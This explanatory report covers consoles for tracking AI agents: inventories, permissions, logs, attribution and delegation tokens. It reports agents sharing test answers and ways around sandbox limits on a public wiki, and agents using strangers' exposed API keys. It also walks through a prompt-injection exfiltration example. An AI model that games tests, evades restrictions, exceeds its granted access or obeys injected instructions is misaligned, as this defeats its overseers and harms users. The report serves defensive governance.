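# A unified view of AI agents: what they accessed, what they did, and how to correct their mistakes

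## What a unified view of AI agents is meant to show

A unified view of AI agents is a single console that shows an organisation's staff all the AI agents at work there, what data and systems the agents can reach, what they have read, what they have changed, and which of those changes people can still correct. IT departments have long called such a console a "single pane of glass". The idea has spread to agents because they now do work that people used to do, such as editing a customer database or sending an email, and the traces of that work are left in many separate places.

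### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, using tools, to reach a goal someone has set. Without tools, a language model only produces text, and a person has to do whatever the text recommends. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that looks after shared standards for agents, the user then has to run each program, send each email and update each record by hand, while the model has incomplete information because it never receives the results.

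In an agent, software sits between the model and the outside world. This software gives the model a list of available operations with a short description of each. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request that names one operation and fills in its details. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input, which the model uses to choose the next step. The cycle continues until the model produces a final answer or a person or preset limit stops it. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the end.

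No sharp line divides agents from other AI systems. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats the difference as a matter of degree, based on how difficult the system's goals are, how complex its surroundings are, how well it copes with the unexpected and how far it works without supervision. An organisation that wants a list of all its agents therefore has to decide first what counts as one.

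Someone also has to connect each agent to each tool. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as a common format for these connections and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. The owner of a system such as a database or mail service sets up a program called an MCP server. As TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* explains, the server offers tools, data and prompts in a standard format, and client software sends it requests on behalf of agents. One server can work with any agent whose software supports MCP.

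Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* gives a short sample request for the MCP specification of 28 July 2026. It contains the method ("tools/call"), the tool ("search"), the argument ("otters"), and the name and version of the calling application. The method and tool name also appear in the header of the web request, so software along the route can record them without opening the body. The same specification removed the session, which used to link a client's successive requests to a server. Developers who need continuity should now issue an explicit handle and have the model pass it back with each call, according to the project's own announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026). Someone watching this traffic therefore sees single calls with an application's name attached, but nothing in the sample identifies the person behind the call or the task it belongs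 to.

Traffic of this kind is growing fast, though the figures come from parties with a stake in the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year, but downloads don't measure how many agents are at work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports a figure closer to actual use. By August, ChatGPT users were triggering 98 times as many MCP tool calls as in January, though the multiple is probably that large partly because the January count was low.

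### An invented case: the customer merge

Suppose a company tells an agent to merge duplicate records in its customer database. The agent reads 2,000 records and picks out 60 pairs that look like one customer entered twice. It merges each pair into one record, deletes the 60 leftover records and emails 60 customers a confirmation that lists the merged addresses. Five of the pairs each belonged to two different people. Before anyone notices, staff edit two of those five merged records during routine work.

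A one-sentence instruction has led to 180 changes: 60 merges, 60 deletions and 60 emails. Five of the emails gave a customer someone else's address. If every tool call did what the agent requested, no system raised an error, and the company will learn of the mistakes only when a customer complains or an employee comes across a record that makes no sense.

### From the single pane of glass to questions about agents

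The phrase "single pane of glass" comes from the management of computer networks and data centres. TechTarget's *single pane of glass* defines it as a management console that shows data from several sources on one screen. The blog Networking Nerd's *Panes of Stained Glass* traces the phrase to a time when administrators configured a system in one program and monitored it in another, until the open windows on the desktop resembled the panes of a window. Cisco (2015) describes a typical case, its own IT department, which managed its wired and wireless networks in separate systems and was moving both into one view. HP used the phrase as a slogan for years.

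Engineers soon grew sceptical of the single pane of glass. Networking Nerd complains that vendors often put several unrelated programs behind one web address and call the result unified. He compares it to stained glass because the joins remain visible. A columnist in ITPro's *Single pane of glass offers no real transparency* objects that almost no one has the skills to interpret everything on such a screen. Donnie Berkholz, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *IT ops seek the mythical 'single pane of glass' tool*, offers the most useful correction. He says the aim should be one pane for a particular person in a particular situation, with different displays built on a common store of data. This suits agents well. After the customer merge, a privacy officer wants to know whose addresses went to whom, while the database manager wants the list of altered records, and both need to draw on the same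 underlying data.

Definitions of the pane also vary in scope. TechTarget describes it as a display. IBM's *Single pane of glass* calls it a "single source of truth", which is a much stronger claim, because a console usually holds copies of data whose authoritative version is stored elsewhere. IT staff call that authoritative store, such as the customer database, the system of record. The current commercial version of the pane, which IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* describes, displays information and also enforces rules.

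For agents, the view has to let staff answer five questions.

| Question | Answer in the customer merge |
|---|---|
| Which agents exist, and what can each of them reach? | The merging agent can reach the customer database and the email system |
| For whom did the agent act? | For the person or system that gave the instruction |
| What did the agent read? | 2,000 customer records |
| What did it change? | 60 merges and 60 deletions in the database, and 60 emails to customers |
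| What can staff put right? | The five wrong merges, with care for two later edits; nobody can call back the five emails |

A unified view should show what an agent read separately from what it changed, because reading doesn't alter the data. Someone who inspects the customer database after the run will find the merged records, but no sign that the agent also read 1,880 records it didn't change. The database would look the same even if the agent had copied those records to an outside service.

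To determine what staff can put right, the company needs answers to all the other questions and some further information. To separate the five wrong pairs, it needs the contents of the deleted records. It also needs to know about the two edits that employees made afterwards, or a repair will erase them. A console that shows only agent activity will not include those edits.

### Log, trace and audit trail

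A unified view draws on three kinds of record, whose names people often use loosely. A log is a list of events that software writes as it runs, usually with the time of each. A trace records the model's outputs, tool calls and tool results from one run, in order, mainly so that developers can debug it. An audit trail is a lasting, protected record of who did what to which data and under what authority, kept as evidence.

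The deletion of one customer record could appear in the database's log, the agent's trace and the audit trail. The log records the time and an account name. The trace shows that the deletion followed a comparison that led the agent to treat two people as one. The audit trail records the deletion alongside the instruction and the permission under which the agent acted, in a form that the agent's developers cannot alter unnoticed. A trace that developers may edit, or throw away after a week, can be excellent for finding a bug but of little use in a dispute with a customer.

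Monitoring an agent during a run also differs from auditing it afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a messaging service, where a filter can delete a harmful message at once without anyone keeping the conversation, but a later investigation needs a stored copy. Monitoring can stop an action, but it requires an immediate decision, so it catches only what is recognisable at the time. Chan and colleagues think it is best suited to clear rules, such as limits on permitted tools or caps on usage. A rule against deleting more than 20 customer records without approval would have halted the merging agent. But if all 60 pairs looked alike in the data, no such rule could have separated the five wrong ones from the 55 right ones. To find those five, someone with knowledge the agent lacked has to review the record afterwards.

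In *Why AI auditability is what every security leader should be talking about*, Ravi Soin argues that auditing has become continuous and happens in real time. This fairly describes how security teams now collect their data, but they still need to review past activity because some errors become visible only days later.

### Why ordinary application logs fall short

In an opinion piece, Soin, the head of security at the software company Smartsheet, describes finding AI tools in use across the business, including some the company had never approved. He asked several vendors what data their models had accessed and what actions the models had taken. He writes that the vendors gave little detail because they had not built the means to record this information. This is one executive's experience, but there is reason to expect the same elsewhere because application logs were designed for a different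 kind of software.

An ordinary program follows steps a programmer wrote in advance. If its log contains "merge job finished, 60 pairs", an engineer can open the code and find the exact rule it used to match the pairs. Shavit and colleagues define agentic systems partly by the absence of such a specification. An agent may match one pair on telephone numbers and the next on a similar surname, and two runs with the same instruction can take different routes. The code does not contain the reason for a particular merge, so the organisation must capture whatever evidence of it exists during the run. Shavit and colleagues warn that asking the agent afterwards is likely to produce an invented justification, and that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works does not always match how it reached its answer.

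An agent's work can also be spread across systems that keep separate logs. The customer merge touched a database and an email system. The email log contains 60 messages but no sign that they followed from a merge, and the database log contains no emails. Chan and colleagues describe this as a difference in what each party can see. The company that operates the agent (the "deployer") has access in principle to all of its inputs and outputs, but a tool's provider sees only the requests that reach that tool. An agent can also start other agents to handle parts of a task, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no way to tell when one had done so.

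Logs may not identify which agent acted, because agents often use an employee's login or access key. If the merging agent used the login of the employee who gave the instruction, the database log would show that employee deleting 60 customers. Several agents may also share one key, which makes them indistinguishable in the log. *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), by the consulting firm BRG, lists shared keys as a reason companies struggle to determine which agent acted and what data it accessed.

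*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activity automatically and in detail, which makes their actions in some respects easier to follow than a human employee's. A clerk who merged the same 60 pairs by hand would probably leave no record of why. The difficulty, according to the same paper, is that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

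### Early statements of the idea

The 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues already contains much of what vendors now sell. They proposed that whoever operates an agent should give its user a ledger of the agent's actions. They saw this as a lighter measure than human approval of each step, one that lets people see more without slowing the agent down. But they added that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval beforehand. By that standard, the merging agent should have asked before it sent any email, since a ledger would have listed the 60 messages only when it was too late to stop them. Shavit and colleagues also suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, like a business registration, so that others could trace harm to an accountable person. They proposed that a user who shuts an agent down should also be able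 to shut down every agent it has started.

Chan and colleagues gave the subject its usual name, "visibility", in 2024, soon after the white paper. They use the term to mean information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They examine three ways to get it: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Their focus was more on public oversight than on the management of one company. In one of their examples, a regulator receives reports of a financial scam, matches the identifier on the transactions to a description of the agent, and asks the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down. A company's own console has a narrower purpose but needs the same information.

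Both papers also treat the record itself as a risk. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which a deployer or a government could abuse for surveillance. They propose collecting more data for riskier activities and giving each investigator only the detail that the inquiry requires. In the customer merge, a trace that preserves everything the agent read is also a second copy of 2,000 customers' details.

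The central demand is now called auditability. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both while it works and after it has finished. Auditability puts more weight than the 2023 ledger did on protecting the record, which should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected. It also covers the whole chain of execution, including any other agents that took part. In the customer merge, an investigator should be able to pick any of the 60 pairs and find out which details the agent compared, what it did next, and on whose instruction.

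## The inventory: which agents exist and what each can reach

The inventory lists each AI agent in use at an organisation, with its owner, tools and permissions. The rest of a unified view depends on it, because staff can't look up the actions of an agent they don't know about. An employee can connect an agent to a company account within minutes, without asking the IT department. Security staff call these unregistered agents "shadow" agents.

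### What one entry contains

A reader should be able to learn from an entry what the agent is for, the worst it could do and who to call about it. The entry for the merging agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the merging agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Manager of the customer database |
| Purpose | Merge duplicate customer records |
| Model | Name and version of the language model |
| Tools | Search, merge and delete records; send email |
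| Credentials | A database login and a key to the email service |
| Data reachable | All customer records, including billing details |
| Status | Active |

The owner is accountable for the agent but may be neither its builder nor one of its users. An article in The Hacker News that promotes the security vendor Token Security also recommends recording the agent's users and origin, and warns that the owner can be hard to identify. Nobody can tell whether a permission is excessive without knowing the agent's purpose. For example, the right to delete customer records is necessary for an agent that merges duplicates but excessive for one that writes a newsletter.

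The credentials field should name each login, key or token and list where it works, but leave out the secret itself. Anthropic does this for Claude's connection to GitLab, a platform where software teams store and review code. The administration page lists the token and where it applies, and a separate proxy adds the token to each request, so the model never receives it. The identity-security company SailPoint says credentials are harder to track on employees' own machines, where developer tools often keep them in configuration files.

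Commercial registries have more fields than the table above, but these are not always filled. Microsoft's registry, for example, also has fields for an agent's publisher, certifications and usage. But for agents in its Copilot assistant, Microsoft provides capabilities, data sources and actions only for custom ones.

### How organisations find their agents

An agent is easiest to list when someone builds it. Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry* explains that agents made by Microsoft, or by its customers in Copilot Studio, enter the registry automatically. A company can also import lists of agents that its staff build on other platforms. Neither method finds a script on a developer's laptop. Microsoft also warns that, even on its own platform, some older "blueprints", the templates for agent identities, may not appear until someone registers them.

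Sign-in records reveal some agents that nobody registered. When an employee connects an outside application to a company account, the two systems commonly use OAuth, a standard under which the employee approves a list of permissions ("scopes") and the application receives a token instead of a password. The approval record names the application, the employee and the scopes, but software still has to estimate whether the application is an agent. This method misses agents that use a key someone copied into a settings file, because no approval takes place. It also misses approvals in a browser the company doesn't manage.

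A company can also monitor traffic between agents and tools by sending it through a gateway. Palo Alto Networks sells one for traffic between agents and remote MCP servers, and claims in *Secure AI Agents* (2026) that it provides extensive audit trails of the servers and tools agents use, provided all traffic passes through it. When a developer runs a downloaded MCP server on her own laptop, the traffic to that server doesn't pass through the gateway. The gateway also can't reveal an agent before the agent makes its first call.

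Security software on employees' machines can search for agents. The vendor Akto uses CrowdStrike Falcon, a widely used program of this kind, to run scripts that look for AI coding tools and MCP configuration files. SailPoint's search uses just two commands, one that lists directories and one that reads files. Such a search can find an agent that nobody has started yet. It misses agents in the cloud, agents on private machines and any tool the script doesn't look for.

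None of these methods would detect an employee who exports the customer list and gives it to an agent on a home computer. The only clue would be the database's log of the export.

### Permissions granted, effective and used

An entry for "data reachable" can refer to granted, effective or used permissions. Granted permissions are those an administrator has assigned to the agent. Effective permissions are what the agent can do given all the rules and everything it inherits from others. Used permissions are those it has exercised so far.

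Suppose an administrator gives the merging agent a set of permissions *A*, which includes deleting any customer record. The employee who instructs it has the set *U*, which includes the payroll system but only lets her delete customers in her own region. The agent's effective permissions depend on how it signs in:

- With the employee's login, they are *U*. The agent can now open payroll, which nobody intended.
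- With its own login, they are *A*. The employee can have the agent delete customers she could not delete herself.
- If each system checks both, they are *A ∩ U*, meaning only what both sets allow. The agent can delete customers in her region and cannot open payroll.

GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends checking both, an arrangement GitLab calls composite identity.

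An agent can also extend its reach through other agents. If the merging agent can ask a billing agent to issue refunds, it can cause a refund even though its own entry contains no billing permission. To work out its effective reach, staff have to add whatever the billing agent will do on request, then do the same for any agent the billing agent can call. Microsoft has announced a tool that covers part of this work. From June, its Defender security software would map each local agent to its device, its MCP servers, the identities associated with it and the cloud resources those identities can reach (Microsoft, 2026).

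Rules on individual tools further limit what an agent can reach. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes three settings for each tool: always allow, always ask a person, or always deny. A project can tighten the rules set by the group above it but not loosen them, and if the software keeps failing to look up the rules, the agent gets no tools at all. But a tool with no rule defaults to "always allow", so a new customer starts with the widest permissions.

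A record of the permissions an agent has used can show which ones it may not need. If the merging agent never opened the billing details, its owner could probably remove that access without harm. To judge the worst case, though, staff need the agent's effective permissions, because on its next run it may use access it hasn't used before.

### How two harmless tools can leak data

Even a correct list of permissions can hide a danger that comes from combining them. Suppose a company gives its customer service agent two tools. One reads customer records but cannot change them. The other fetches public web pages so the agent can check delivery times. A reviewer who looks at each tool separately would approve both, since the first has no connection to the outside and the second has no access to private data.

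An outsider now submits a message through the company's contact form, and the company's software stores it in a customer record. In the message, the outsider asks the reader to look up a certain web page and add the customer's telephone number to the end of its address. The agent reads the record, and the model treats the message as an instruction. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The agent calls the second tool with the longer address. To fetch the page, the tool sends that address to the outsider's web server, which records the number in its log. The agent has sent out private data with a tool that everyone considered read-only.

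To catch this, a reviewer has to check every combination of a tool that reads private data and a tool that sends requests outside the company. The two tools can also belong to different agents, if the agent that reads the records can call the one that fetches pages. Removing either tool closes the path, and so does a network rule that allows only approved web addresses, provided the outsider doesn't control one of them. The merging agent had both kinds of tool from the start, database access and email, and it disclosed five customers' addresses without any attacker.

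### GitLab: activity in software projects

On 20 October 2026 GitLab (2026) announced the beta of its AI Governance Dashboard, which covers agents that write and change code. The dashboard counts agents, sessions and tool calls over the past seven or 30 days and shows who used which agent on which project. For agents on GitLab's Duo Agent Platform, staff can open a session and see the prompt, the model, the tools and MCP servers, and the project it changed. The dashboard also covers Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which run on developers' machines. *Enable ai_governance_dashboard by default for the 19.4 beta rollout* limited the first beta to GitLab's own agents and left outside agents such as these for the next version.

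Preparation differs for outside agents, because someone has to run a GitLab setup command. The command installs hooks for Claude Code, which are small pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's work. An extra option for Cursor and Codex adds a background job that sends their sessions every 30 minutes. An early build, described in GitLab's *feat*, asked developers for consent and cancelled the installation if they refused. Coverage therefore depends on setting up each machine, and a Claude Code installation without the hooks would not show up.

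Records for GitLab's own agents come from its AI Gateway, which handles their sessions. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the records are not stored until an administrator turns storage on. A customer that runs its own gateway must also configure it to forward the events, or the dashboard receives none. Some automated processes keep only metadata, such as the model and the tool names, without prompts or responses. GitLab promises in its announcement a record of "every agent action", but this can be true only for agents whose owners have completed the required setup.

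### Microsoft Agent 365: a registry for the whole company

Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365 with a registry intended as "a single source of truth", from which administrators could also quarantine unapproved agents. The product went on general sale in May 2026 at 15 dollars per user per month. It collects an inventory record and activity data for each agent. Its scope is much wider than GitLab's, covering Microsoft's own agents, those that customers build with Microsoft's tools, and those of partner companies such as Zendesk.

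Microsoft offers a preview feature called registry sync for agents on four outside platforms, run by Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks. An administrator enters credentials for each platform and presses a button to import its agents. Microsoft plans to add scheduled imports in a later release. The registry isn't updated between imports, so a new agent on Amazon's platform, for example, doesn't appear until someone presses the button again.

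Local agents need different preparation. The Microsoft page that lists them requires an E3 licence, an administrator role and devices enrolled in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. At launch in May, Microsoft could detect only one local agent, OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and only on Windows devices. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool were to follow "soon".

Microsoft has also had trouble keeping its agent inventory in one place. Agents used to appear in separate registries in its Entra identity service and its Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft began to merge the two after customers complained. Entra still shows only agents that have an Entra identity. Microsoft's Defender portal also has an agent inventory, and a Microsoft dashboard for security chiefs offers a "full AI inventory".

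### Okta: logins and permissions

Okta sells software that manages employees' logins, and its product for finding agents starts from those logins. Okta's *AI agent discovery in ISPM* lists three kinds of source for finding agents. A browser plugin captures OAuth approvals, connectors import agents built in Salesforce Agentforce and Microsoft Copilot Studio, and CrowdStrike Falcon supplies agents and MCP servers from employees' machines. The console shows each agent's owner, its permissions and the resources it could affect. It shows more about what an agent can reach than about what it did.

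Customers have to connect each source separately. The plugin must be on every managed browser. Okta's *Discover shadow AI agents using the SAM plugin* says the first data may take up to two days to appear, with daily updates after that. For each approval, staff see the application that requested access, the application that holds the data, the scopes, the users and the dates of first and latest use. If an approval looks suspicious, Okta advises contacting the user, then registering the agent or taking action against it.

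Okta's coverage has grown. Its older help page, *AI agents*, lists Salesforce Agentforce as the only builder platform whose agents the product could find. DQ Channels' *Okta Agent Discovery for shadow AI security unveiled* reported that, when Okta launched the feature, the company argued that agents work mainly in applications, not on networks or devices. Okta later added a source on devices, which suggests that login data alone missed too many agents.

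### The argument for a single console

The case for one console is that it gives a company control of its agents. It does so if the company can connect all its agents to it, staff can compare the records from different platforms there, and people who see a problem act on it.

**Connecting every agent.** The security vendor Lasso Security promises a "single pane of glass" that shows every AI agent in a company. The documentation of the three consoles above gives reason to doubt this, since each lists the sources it supports and what must be installed. A console also can't show how many agents it misses. A company can estimate this by comparing two methods, as biologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a search of employees' machines finds 40 agents and the sign-in records reveal 30, with 20 on both lists. The machine search has then found two-thirds of the agents in the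 sign-in records. If it also found two-thirds of all agents, the company has about 60, but the two lists together contain only 50. The real number is higher if both methods tend to miss the same agents, such as those on home computers.

GitHub, GitLab's main rival, also has a console, and both companies record roughly the same facts about an agent's session. The field names below come from GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026), GitLab's documentation and GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)*.

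| Fact | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acted | `actor_is_agent` | The event's author is a service account |
| Person behind it | `user`, `user_id` | `human_author_id` and related fields |
| A session started | `agent_session.task`, also used for ends and failures | `ai_agent_session_started` |

An engineer could translate one set into the other in an afternoon, but would need to know the exceptions. For example, when a GitLab session uses a person's own token, GitLab records that person as the author and omits the extra fields. A report filtered by service account would miss the session.

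Totals are harder to reconcile than fields, because the consoles don't count the same thing. GitLab's *Add connected agents to AI governance metrics* counts outside agents by registered machine, so three developers using Claude Code on four machines count as four agents. Okta's browser page lists approvals, and Microsoft's registry lists agents as their platforms define them. Adding these figures together would be meaningless. *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), from the market analysts at IDC, argues that rules designed for business platforms such as Salesforce's rarely carry over to the more technical platforms where developers build agents from scratch. The premise therefore holds for basic facts, such as who acted and when, but not for much of the rest.

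**Acting on what staff see.** The evidence is weakest here. IDC reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls to contain an agent and that 35% could not shut down a rogue one, but the article gives neither the sample nor the questions. If the figures are roughly right, many companies could watch an agent misbehave and have no quick way to stop it. Microsoft's console can block common ways of running OpenClaw, but for agents on outside platforms it can offer only the actions that each platform's interface supports. Staff also need a reason to act. In the customer merge, an up-to-date console would not have given them one, because it would have shown a registered agent using its permissions for their stated purpose.

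### False confidence, and the case for several views

The Hacker News article argues that, because of this weakness, an inventory without enforcement gives a company "a dangerous kind of confidence": staff feel in control while the agents carry on as before. The article offers no measurements, and its sponsor sells enforcement, but the argument is plausible. A manager who sees 50 agents on a screen, each with an owner and a green light, has less reason to ask about the ten that aren't shown.

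A company does better to introduce enforcement and the inventory together. It can't write a rule for a specific agent without knowing that the agent exists, but some controls also work on unknown agents. A network rule that blocks all but approved web addresses also stops unknown agents whose traffic crosses that network. Palo Alto Networks' gateway keeps each newly registered MCP server disabled until an administrator approves it. If agents can reach company data only through such a gateway, a developer with an unregistered agent has to report it to get it working, which helps to build the inventory.

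The main alternative to a single console is a federated view, in which each platform keeps its own detailed console and the company maintains a short common list that links each agent to its full records. This suits the finding that only the basic facts compare well. It also avoids gathering powerful credentials in one place. To import agents from Amazon's platform, Microsoft asks for a key that can also run and delete them. To import agents from Databricks, it asks for an account with administrator access to the workspace. Anyone who broke into a console with such connections could interfere with agents across several platforms.

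A problem with federation, as The Hacker News points out, is that no single platform has a complete record of an agent's identity, access and ownership. In the customer merge, for example, the merges and emails are in separate logs with nothing to link them. They could be linked without a full central copy of everything if both systems recorded the same identifiers for the agent, the run and the person who gave the instruction. A short central list with shared identifiers is therefore the more realistic aim for a company with agents on many platforms, while one that buys nearly everything from a single vendor may do well with that vendor's console.

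## Attribution: which agent acted, and for whom

Attribution links an action to the agent that took it, the agent to the person or system it acted for, and the action to the task that person or system authorised. After the customer merge, staff need to know which agent acted so they can stop the right program, which person it acted for so they can find out what she wanted, and which task she authorised so they can judge whether a particular deletion was part of it.

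A record can contain one of these links and lack the others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confine it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. The review found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

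### How each link breaks

A shared API key doesn't identify which agent acted. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access. The service can check the key but not which program sent it. If the merging agent shares its email key with a newsletter agent, staff can't tell the two apart in the log, and cancelling the key would cut off both agents' access to email.

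Agents can also use API keys that belong to strangers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had searched the web for exposed keys and used them to collect data from an FBI crime statistics site. One key came from an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub. The statistics were public, so the agents gained little, but anyone who relied on the key to identify the visitor would have suspected its owner.

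When an employee signs in to the customer database, her browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends with every request so that the site recognises her. If an agent controls the browser, its requests include the same cookie, and the log records its actions as hers. This is harder to notice than a shared key because the log entry looks complete. She can't use the log to show that the agent deleted records, and the company can't use it to disprove her claim if she deleted them herself and blamed the agent. Speed can suggest that an agent acted, since nobody merges 60 pairs of records by hand in two minutes, but it doesn't help when the agent works at a person's pace.

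When agents call other agents, the link to the person gets longer and easier to lose. Suppose the merging agent notices that a customer paid the same invoice twice and asks a billing agent to refund one payment. The payment service records that the billing agent issued the refund. The billing agent's trace contains a request from the merging agent, and only the merging agent's trace leads back to the employee. She asked for a merge and may have no right to issue refunds. Security engineers call a program in the billing agent's position a "confused deputy", because it uses its own authority for someone who may lack it. Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation can also branch and merge, so when a billing agent combines requests from two employees into one batch of payments, no one person requested the whole batch.

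Even when the log names the right agent and the right person, it may not show which task an action belonged to. If the employee gives the merging agent two jobs in one morning, to merge duplicates and to delete closed accounts, every deletion from either job has the same two names beside it in the log. To tell the jobs apart, the company needs each log entry to include an identifier for the run that produced it.

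The best available figures on how often companies can attribute agents' actions come from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 24 February 2026) reports that 28% of respondents could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system in all their environments, 46% could in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey, and the article gives neither the number of respondents nor the survey dates. The figures are respondents' own assessments, which nobody tested by asking them to trace an actual action.

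In the same survey, 45% said they had end-to-end tracing of sessions, but only 28% could attribute actions everywhere. The gap is plausible because even a detailed trace leads to the wrong name if the session began with a shared key or a borrowed login.

### Recording delegation with token exchange

A company can link an agent to the person it acts for by giving the agent a credential that names both. OAuth, the standard behind the approvals that employees give to outside applications, has an extension for this called token exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. For the customer merge, it would work as follows.

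1. Anna, the employee, signs in. The company's authorisation server, the system that issues credentials, creates a token that names her.
2. The merging agent has a token of its own. It sends both tokens to the authorisation server, Anna's as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token", and requests access to the customer database.
3. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and that company policy allows this agent to act for Anna. It then issues a new token, which works only for the database and only for certain operations.
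4. The agent attaches the new token to each request. The database checks the server's signature and can write both names in its log.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "anna",
  "scope": "customers:merge customers:delete",
  "exp": 1790845200,
  "act": { "sub": "merging-agent" }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the authorisation server, and the audience (`aud`) is the system that should accept the token. The subject (`sub`) is Anna, and the actor (`act`) is the agent working on her behalf. The scope lists the permitted operations. The expiry time (`exp`) is 9:00 UTC on 1 October 2026, written in seconds since the start of 1970.

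For the refund, the merging agent first obtains a similar token addressed to the billing agent. The billing agent takes this token to the authorisation server along with its own and exchanges them for one that the payment service will accept:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "anna",
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1790845200,
  "act": {
    "sub": "billing-agent",
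    "act": { "sub": "merging-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the current request, and the inner actor is the agent that called it. Anna remains the subject throughout. If the payment service stores these fields with the refund, an investigator can read the whole delegation chain from a single entry.

The authorisation server must decide at each exchange whether to accept the chain. Under RFC 8693, the payment service may base its decision on Anna, the scope and the billing agent, but not on the earlier agent, which is listed only for information. A company that wants to stop the merging agent from triggering refunds must therefore do so at the authorisation server. The standard also lets the server's policy determine whether permissions shrink from one hop to the next. Surapani and colleagues consider shrinking permissions a mark of a well-formed system. If Anna cannot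 issue refunds, the server should refuse the exchange, even if the billing agent has the authority to issue them.

The standard also permits "impersonation", in which the new token names Anna and has no actor field. The database then can't distinguish the agent from Anna, as in the browser case. So when a vendor says its product "supports token exchange", the buyer should also ask whether the tokens contain the actor field and whether the receiving systems store it.

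### Valid authority and the wrong task

The signature proves that the authorisation server issued the token and that nobody has altered it since. If the server applied its rules correctly, both Anna and the agent had valid credentials and the company allowed the agent to act for her. The token doesn't prove who is using it, because an ordinary token works for anyone who has a copy. Companies can reduce that risk by tying the token to a secret key that only the agent's software holds.

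The token also doesn't show what Anna asked for. The merging agent would send the same valid token with all 60 merges, including the five that combined different people. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the requested action is allowed. An agent with a valid token can still lack the authority for a particular request.

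They propose making that decision at every tool call instead of once at the start. The check would consider the chain of people and agents, the operation, its target, the details supplied, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. If it had access to Anna's task, which was to merge records, it could block the refund as outside that task. But it would allow the five wrong merges, because they had the right operation, the right target and the right person behind them.

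The origin of a request matters because of prompt injection. If a message hidden in a customer record tells the merging agent to delete another customer, the agent's request still has a genuine token with Anna's name on it. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where the content behind an action came from. RFC 8693 covers only the passing of authority. A company can add the run's identifier to the token so that an investigator can find the trace, which should contain both Anna's instruction and the hidden message.

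The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on how such standards should apply to agents. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software and AI agents and invited comments until April. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents, limit their authority and link actions to the agents that took them. The concept paper imposes no requirements, so companies that adopt delegation tokens now are relying on a general standard without settled rules for agents.

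### The German wiki: attribution from outside

All of this assumes that one company controls the agent, the authorisation server and the logs. The owner of a public website controls none of these when an unknown agent visits. A case from 2026 shows how much outsiders can still learn about an agent.

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, though hardly anyone still used it. On 4 September 2026 the research group Nightingale reported that AI agents had begun using it in mid-May as a message board to share test answers and ways around their restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives the researchers' count as roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits, while Reuters reported more than 15,000. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents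 signed with 3,700 different names. One agent can use several names, so this is not a count of agents.

The researchers had several kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's:

- **Names.** About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- **Network addresses.** By the researchers' count, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.
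- **Related visits.** The wiki also received traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service with which ChatGPT fetches web pages, and visits from addresses associated with OpenAI.
- **Timing.** The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.
- **Content.** The posts dealt with test questions and the limits of a restricted environment, which suggests that a developer was testing its models.

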